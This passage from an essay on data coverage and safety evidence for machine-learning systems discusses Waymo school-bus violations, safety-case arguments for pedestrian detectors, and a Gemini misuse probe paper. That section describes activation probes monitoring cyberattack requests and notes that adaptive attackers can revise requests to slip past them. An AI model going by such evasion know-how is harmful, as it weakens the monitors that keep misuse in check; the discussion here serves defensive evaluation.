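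The best-documented violation after the correction happened on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in clear daylight and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

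Here the car did flag its uncertainty, and the human answer was wrong. If a company used such answers as training labels, this one would have trained the system to make the same error. Comparing the car with other drivers would not have helped much, because five other vehicles passed the same bus. The cameras on the bus separately recorded what happened. In a city without such cameras, the exchange might have looked routine.

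Violations continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one in Austin on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

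The strength of the evidence from those months without a citation depends on the number of encounters. In January, Waymo's safety chief mentioned thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000 stopped buses a week, about 20 school weeks would give 40,000 encounters, and the citation rate would be below about one in 13,000. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it. If only one violation in five led to a citation, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about one in 2,700. The calculation also assumes that the software did not change, which is unlikely. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and that count would replace the guess of 2,000.

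None of these official records identifies the training data as a cause. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes the fault to the changed prediction method and to the priority given to moving out of the way. The prediction method may well be a trained model, but the report does not describe any training data. NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the inquiry NHTSA opened in November is meant to find the causes of the incidents that occurred after the correction.

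The session with the seven buses suggests that Waymo wanted more examples of bus lights, and the car's query on 12 January was about recognising active signals. Missing examples may therefore have contributed to some of the later violations, though this is an inference. More pictures of buses would not have corrected a car that recognised the bus and then moved out of its way.

### A misuse classifier trained on short inputs

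Unlike Waymo, which learned about its fault after release, Google DeepMind knew of a gap in its training data beforehand, left it there on purpose and tested for the consequences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for requests that ask the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Each detector is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a second language model that reads every request.

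Users send both short and very long requests, but the training data contained no long inputs because training on them would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The test data had nine categories, including attacks in long inputs and ordinary long inputs from random traffic. Five of these categories also appeared in the training data. Only two appeared in the validation data, which the team used to set the thresholds, and both consisted of short inputs.

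The probes showed little or no over-fitting on the validation data, even after 1,000 passes through the training set, but existing designs generalized poorly to long inputs. One of them, which takes a weighted average over the whole text, raised too many false alarms on these inputs. This is distribution shift by the definitions used here, and a team that looked only at training and validation error would have missed it.

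Kramár and colleagues improved accuracy on long inputs mostly by changing how a probe combines its scores from different parts of a text. They still trained the new designs only on short inputs, so a gap in the training data does not always require more data. However, the redesign addressed only length, and the team found that performing well across all the kinds of input also required varied training data.

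Passing uncertain cases to a full language model reduced errors further. With about 8% of inputs passed on, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as the language model still had a lower error than the language model alone. The language model never checks an input that the probe misjudges with confidence, so those mistakes go unnoticed, as they do in a car that saves clips only when something seems wrong. Checking a random sample of the inputs that the probe did not pass on would give an estimate of how often this happens.

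Field records are weaker evidence here than on the road in one respect, because people who want help with an attack can choose and revise their requests to escape detection, which pedestrians do not try to do. Even if a million ordinary requests produced no failures, the limit of 3 ÷ n would not apply to the failure rate on attackers' requests. The team states that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

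## Whether the evidence supports the claim of safety

A team that has described its domain, measured its data and monitored its detector in the field still needs an argument that connects these results to safety. Engineers at the car supplier Bosch, some of them working with the University of York, developed such an argument for object and pedestrian detectors between 2017 and 2019. Researchers have since checked parts of its logic and tried to quantify it.

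### From sub-goals to three gaps

In 2017, Burton and colleagues took the claim that the remaining risk from weaknesses in a car's object detector is acceptable, and split it into five sub-goals. One is that the environment is well defined and that the training data reflect it. The other four require the detector to cope with gradual changes in the environment, behave consistently in critical situations, work on the car's computer as it did on the developers' machines, and keep working when the manufacturer changes something around it, such as the camera's lens or height. A perfect dataset would meet the sub-goal about training data and help with some of the others, but it couldn't show, for instance, that the car's computer runs the network correctly.

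The 2018 safety case by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, which Gauerhof reprints, groups the evidence by three gaps between what people intend and what the detector does. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The intended task is more varied than the written one | The specification does not mention firefighters | Hazard analysis, accident databases, written assumptions, field observation |
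| Semantic gap | The description relies on knowledge that people take for granted | Two labellers disagree about whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian | Specifications of the training and validation data, checks of how well these match reality |
| Deductive gap | The description is right, but the trained model rests on a false assumption | The detector has learned to respond to zebra stripes | Checks on the mix of data, measures against over-fitting and under-fitting, robustness tests, study of what the network has learned |

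The terms vary somewhat between sources. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses "semantic gap" for any difference between what people intend and what they specify, which is close to what the 2018 safety case calls "underspecification".

The three gaps have 15 sub-goals in total, supported by 34 suggested items of evidence. Only one of the sub-goals is that the dataset is sufficient for the intended task, and it depends on the description, since the data will probably lack whatever the description omits. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton acknowledge that they have not justified their assumptions that closing the three gaps is enough and that people understand the intended task well. They also did not evaluate the sub-goals for a real detector, and they note that the industry had not agreed on how much evidence is sufficient.

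Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, then asked why anyone should trust such evidence. They marked six points where a safety case needs a further argument:

- the assumptions about the domain and the rest of the car are valid;
- the performance targets are strict enough for the whole system to be safe;
- the training process and the type of model are suitable;
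- the training data are sufficient;
- the test data are sufficient;
- the results on the test data support the claim about performance.

Test data must represent the operating domain and be able to expose the faults that matter. The results must correlate with performance in operation and extend to untested inputs, even when the causes of failure on those inputs are unknown.

### Five premises and a contract

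Put as simply as possible, the argument from data to safety has five premises:

1. The description captures the conditions that matter to the detector.
2. The data cover the description.
3. A detector trained on such data performs well enough throughout the described domain.
4. If it did not, the tests would reveal it.
5. In operation, the detector stays within the described domain.

Someone who is 95% confident of each premise can be only 75% to 95% confident that all five are true, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Good tests can remove some of the need to rely on these premises, because a team whose tests would reveal poor performance does not have to assume that the training data had the intended effect.

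The 2019 paper states the conclusion as a contract:

P(G | A) > required level

A is the set of assumptions, such as the limits of the operational design domain and a working camera. G is the guarantee, for instance that the detector finds the pedestrians within 50 metres. The detector meets the contract if the probability of G given A exceeds the required level.

The original notation applies this probability to every single input, which is odd, because a fixed detector is simply right or wrong about any one image. Burton and colleagues say that they did not intend a complete mathematical model. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a clearer version that weights each input by how likely it is to occur. If the inputs are grouped into K conditions, it becomes

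P(G | A) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where w is a condition's share of operation within the assumptions and s is the share of inputs in that condition for which the guarantee holds.

A coverage figure does not include w or s. Suppose a training set fully covers two conditions, day and night, and 90% of pedestrians appear by day. One detector trained on this set detects 99% of pedestrians by day and 95% at night, so P(G | A) is 98.6%. A second detector, trained on the same set but with a smaller network, detects 97% by day and 60% at night, so P(G | A) is 93.3%. In a town where 40% of pedestrians appear at night, the second detector's figure falls to 82.2%. Coverage is 100% in all three cases.

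Coverage of the *test* data limits how far the true value can be from the measured one, provided the team weights each condition by its share of operation. Suppose the tested conditions account for 95% of encounters and the detector misses 3% of pedestrians in them. The overall miss rate is then between 2.85%, if the detector misses nobody in the untested conditions, and 7.85%, if it misses everybody. SMIRK's limit of 7% lies within this range, so the test could not show whether the detector met it. A plain count of cells gives no such range, because if 5% of cells are empty, they might account for almost none of the encounters or for a large part of them.

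Burton accepts that nobody can know the weights exactly for a system as complex as a self-driving car. Safety cases therefore use a measured failure rate that counts every test input equally, so the test inputs should reflect the mix expected in operation. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the "assurance gap". More test images reduce the part of the gap that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from unsuitable test data or from ignorance of what makes the detector fail. Burton and Herd consider the gap particularly sensitive to these last two causes.

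### What a description leaves out

The easiest premise to attack is that a description captures what matters. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by four engineers at Bosch, states that determining every relevant property of the world is practically impossible. A description can include light and weather, but the possible combinations of pixel values are practically infinite. A network may also respond to features that people would not think to list.

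The same paper gives a sensible answer, which is that the description does not have to list every detail if the team uses it to decide where and when to record. A team that films real streets on wet nights also records puddles, dustbins and dark coats, even if the description does not mention them. The premise then becomes the weaker and more believable one that whatever the description omits varies in the recordings roughly as it does in traffic.

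This reply is much stronger for real recordings than for simulated or staged ones. It also depends on the number of separate recordings. For example, recordings from fifty wet nights will include many people in dark coats but quite possibly no firefighter.

### Rare conditions add up

A dataset can completely cover a coarse description of the operating context and still miss much of that context. The Bosch engineers write that there will always be a gap between the sampled data and the ODD. They are most concerned about *heavy tails*, where rare events are still too likely to ignore.

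Suppose there are 1,000 rare conditions, each occurring in one encounter out of 100,000, so that together they make up 1% of encounters. If the data contain only half of these conditions and the detector misses 30% of people in the missing half, it misses someone in a condition absent from the data in 0.15% of encounters, or one in 667. Adding the ten most obvious missing conditions to the data would reduce that rate by only 2%.

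The engineers reply that a team need not close the gap completely, but has to analyse it, monitor the vehicles in use and argue that the remaining unknowns contribute little enough risk. They add that unknown scenarios are a problem for every automated vehicle, not just those with neural networks. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect coverage, but it does not show that the remaining risk is small. To show that, the team needs to estimate from observation how often unfamiliar conditions occur and how badly the detector performs in them.

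### From good data to good performance

Good coverage of a condition in the training data is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a detector to perform well in that condition. In the EuroCity experiment, the detector missed a third of heavily occluded pedestrians even after training on such pedestrians. SMIRK's detector found a woman and a road worker almost perfectly without having trained on either.

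Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) show in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* how heavily a safety argument can depend on its training data. In their example, some of a detector's boxes fail to cover the whole pedestrian. For each such box in the training data, they measure how much wider and taller it would have to be to cover the pedestrian. They then enlarge every box in operation by the largest factors found, 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

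The first version of the argument had two premises:

- E1: the training data faithfully approximate the ODD.
- E2: in the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled pedestrian.

In the informal argument, these premises led to the conclusion that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian throughout the ODD. Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a deduction. The conclusion did not follow until they added the premises that the label always surrounds the real pedestrian (E3), and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C (E4). E4 is a geometric fact, but E3 is a substantial claim about label quality, which the informal argument relied on without stating.

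The proof works only because E1 is so strong. Under the formal version of E1, any relation between the detector's output and the image that holds throughout the training data also holds throughout the ODD. Cheng and colleagues call this condition extremely strong and say they chose it to make the example easier to follow.

No real dataset could satisfy E1 if the formula is read literally. It covers every possible property, including the property of belonging to the training set. All training images have this property, so by E1 every image in the ODD would have it too, and the training set would have to contain every image the camera could capture there. E1 also rules out over-fitting by assumption, because a detector that found every pedestrian in the training images would have to find every pedestrian in the ODD.

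A more realistic premise leads to a weaker conclusion. Suppose the team measures the enlargement needed for n pedestrians held out of training, and the next pedestrian comes independently from the same source. Each of the n + 1 people is then equally likely to need the greatest increase in width, so the chance that the next one needs more than all the others is at most 1 ÷ (n + 1). With 9,999 held-out pedestrians, the chance is at most one in 10,000 for width and one in 5,000 for width and height together. This guarantee is probabilistic, applies only to the same mix of conditions, and doesn't cover people for whom the detector produces no box.

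The missing premise about labels also affects calculations of confidence. Some researchers give each item of evidence a confidence value and combine the values with a rule from *Dempster-Shafer theory*, a mathematical theory of evidence. Cheng and colleagues point out that full confidence in E1 and E2 would give full confidence in the conclusion, even though the conclusion does not follow without E3. They therefore treat any such result as an upper bound. The figure of 75% to 95% for the five premises needs the same caution, because there may be a sixth that nobody has noticed.

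### What masking legs revealed

In 2019, Burton and colleagues doubted that ordinary test sets would reveal every serious weakness, and they supported their view with an experiment on hidden body parts. They trained a small network, SqueezeNet, on the CityPersons street images, then looked for *feature maps* that responded to the lower body. A feature map is a grid of values that shows where in an image one of the network's learned patterns occurs.

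In 383 test images from Munich, they masked the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected. A map counted as active if its average value over the lower part of the pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole map. The ten maps in their table were active in 80% to 85% of cases before masking and in 5% to 25% afterwards.

The result confirms that these maps depend on visible legs or something close to them. It is weaker evidence that the detector relies too much on legs. The researchers selected the maps because they responded to the lower body, so a large drop was to be expected when the lower body was covered. They do not report a comparison with masked upper bodies or how many pedestrians the network missed after masking. Other maps might have responded to heads and shoulders well enough to make up for the loss.

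The experiment illustrates a limit of test scores. If nearly everyone in a test set has visible legs, a detector that depends on legs will score well, and the score alone won't show that dependence. Burton and colleagues conclude that test sets can measure overall performance but do not necessarily reveal systematic faults.

Ordinary testing can find this kind of fault. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared detectors' results on labelled street images, without looking inside the detectors, and found that hidden legs raised miss rates. They could do this because their data recorded which body parts were hidden. A team that labels only how much of a person is hidden, such as "25–50%", would average people with hidden legs together with people with hidden heads. Looking inside a network can suggest which distinctions to label, and a labelled test can then measure whether they affect detection.

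The team must also measure something that bears on safety, and Cheng and colleagues show that IoU, the usual score for predicted boxes, may not. Suppose the true box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A predicted box that lies inside it, equally tall but only 30 pixels wide, has an IoU of 0.75 and counts as a hit at the usual cut-off of 0.5. But it leaves out a quarter of the person's width, and a car that treats everything outside the box as free road could hit them. A box 80 pixels wide and 110 tall that contains the whole person has an IoU of only 0.45 and counts as an error, although a car that stayed out of it could not hit the person.

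A team can check whether its tests would reveal a fault by deliberately creating one. Burton and colleagues mention *fault injection* and *mutation testing*, in which engineers introduce errors to see what happens or whether the tests catch them. For a pedestrian detector, the team could train a second version on data that exclude people whose legs are hidden, then run the normal tests on it. If this version's recall on such people is clearly worse than the original's but it still passes, then a pass is no evidence that the original handles them.

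### Outside the contract

A contract that holds only under certain assumptions is silent about everything else. Suppose a detector fails in 0.1% of encounters within its ODD and in 30% of those outside it, and that 2% of encounters are outside. The overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30% = 0.7%

About 86% of the failures happen outside the contract, so P(G | A) can be 99.9% while the system fails about seven times as often as that figure implies.

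The usual reply is that the car should detect when it leaves its domain and then slow down, stop or hand over control. If a monitor detected 90% of these encounters and the car then responded safely, the overall failure rate would fall to about 0.16%. A 90% detection rate is optimistic for conditions that a model has to recognise in an image.

The domain can also change while the car stays on the same streets. Burton's example analysis for a pedestrian detector lists no design-time measure against distribution shift, only a check for unfamiliar inputs during operation. The premise that the detector stays within its domain therefore has to be rechecked for as long as the car is in use.

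### From acceptable risk to a permitted miss rate

None of the Bosch papers calculates how good a detector has to be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, NASA Ames Research Center, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Pai starts with the safety assessment's limit, which allows the system to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. This limit is fairly lenient because the pilots are the main safeguard and the system only assists them.

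As the aircraft approaches a sign, the detector processes 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them, so it fails if there are seven or more misses. If the detector misses the sign in each image independently with probability p, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 7 to 12

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai leaves a margin and sets the limit at 10%, so the detector needs a recall of at least 90% per image. At this limit, the formula gives a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000.

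The requirement on the detector thus depends on the rule that uses its output. By the same formula, the detector could miss about 17% of images if the rule required five detections to confirm a sign, but only about 8% if it required seven.

Pai also derives a test size from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is half the difference between 12.4% and 10%, or 0.012. The permitted chance of exceeding it, δ, is 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images from a representative source.

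The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent, since successive images of one sign are very similar. Pai concedes this but argues that the requirements are still valid because random misses lie between the best case and the worst. By this reasoning, a detector that meets the requirements would also meet the safety objective, even if its errors are systematic.

The 90% recall requirement does not ensure this. Suppose 2% of signs are badly faded, and the detector misses them in 90% of images and the other signs in 8%. The average miss rate is 0.98 × 8% + 0.02 × 90% = 9.6%, which meets the limit of 10%. But the system fails on practically every faded sign, so it fails in about 2% of approaches, 100 times the permitted rate.

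Pai requires the finished system to meet the original limit of 2 in 10,000, and wants developers to verify this without assuming independence. That test would expose the problem with faded signs if the test data included them. It would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, by the 3 ÷ n formula. Pai's method therefore gives a traceable target for the detector, but meeting that target on single images is not enough. The method also leaves out false alarms, and Pai expects stricter requirements once they are included.

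### How much weight coverage should carry

The case for treating coverage as *necessary* evidence is strong for test data. A team cannot measure performance in a condition it has not tested, and the lower the permitted risk, the smaller the permitted gap in coverage. At Pai's limit, untested conditions that made up just 0.02% of taxi operations could use up all the permitted risk. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton similarly argue that driving a set distance safely in road trials is not enough, because the route may not include all the conditions that matter.

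Calling coverage "necessary" is too strong for training data, given SMIRK's success with unfamiliar adults. An empty cell in the training data is a reason to test that condition carefully. If the detector does well on enough independent examples of it, the team has little reason to collect training images just to fill the cell.

Burton's 2022 paper treats coverage as one piece of evidence among many. It divides evidence into four categories: measured failure rates, tests for particular weaknesses, safeguards during operation, and measures taken during design. None of them would typically be enough alone. Its analysis of a pedestrian detector uses coverage of the ODD as the metric for errors caused by an incomplete specification. It uses other metrics for sensitivity to small changes in the image, misleading confidence scores and accidental correlations in the data.

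Coverage can reasonably form part of a safety case, but several weak pieces of evidence make a strong case only if they miss different faults. Suppose three checks each have a 20% chance of missing a given fault. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. But if a hazard analysis, a coverage count and a test plan all use the same list of conditions, all three can miss a fault caused by a condition that is not on the list. Evidence from bus cameras or police reports would add more to such a case than a fourth check based on the same list.

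Pai's approach relies mostly on measured performance. This is attractive because a miss rate directly measures what is being guaranteed, whereas coverage at best helps to explain or predict it. But a measured rate is only as reliable as the mix of test data used to measure it, and the rates required for the most serious hazards are too low to measure before release.

Where there are enough independent test examples, measured performance should be the main evidence, and the team should report it separately for each slice of the data. Coverage of the test data shows which conditions the measurements apply to. Coverage of the training data is more useful for predicting weaknesses and choosing remedies than for proving safety. Where the required failure rate is too low to measure, a better coverage figure can't replace the measurement, so the system has to depend less on the detector, for instance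 by adding another sensor or driving more slowly.

### Evidence against a coverage claim

A claim that the data cover the domain is worth little if no result could count against it. Several findings would do so, but a single missed pedestrian in a well-filled cell would not, because it shows that the detector is imperfect, not that the data lack the condition.

The simplest reason the evidence may not support the claim is that the records are wrong. If a second labeller looks at 200 images marked as fog and finds that 60 show only drizzle, the coverage count for fog is unreliable. Recordings that fit none of the listed values also count against the claim.

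Failures that cluster within a cell suggest that the description is missing an important attribute. Suppose 1,000 test pedestrians from 100 drives all belong to one cell, and the detector misses 50 of them. If 40 of the misses come from three drives, those drives probably share a condition that the description leaves out, such as a dirty windscreen. The cell is full, but it combines conditions under which the detector performs differently.

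Predicting the miss rate in a new place is a harder test. If the description captures what matters, the miss rate for each slice should carry over, and only the mix of slices should change. The detector discussed earlier misses 30% of people on wet nights and 2% otherwise. In a new town where wet nights account for 10% of encounters, it should miss 4.8%, or 96 out of 2,000 pedestrians. If it misses 150 out of 2,000 independent pedestrians, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The description is missing something that differs between the towns and affects the detector.

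Before testing, the team should write down which results would make it withdraw the claim. Otherwise it can respond to every failure by adding an exclusion to the ODD. Each exclusion can raise P(G | A) without changing the detector, but it makes the road safer only if the car stops relying on the detector in the excluded condition.
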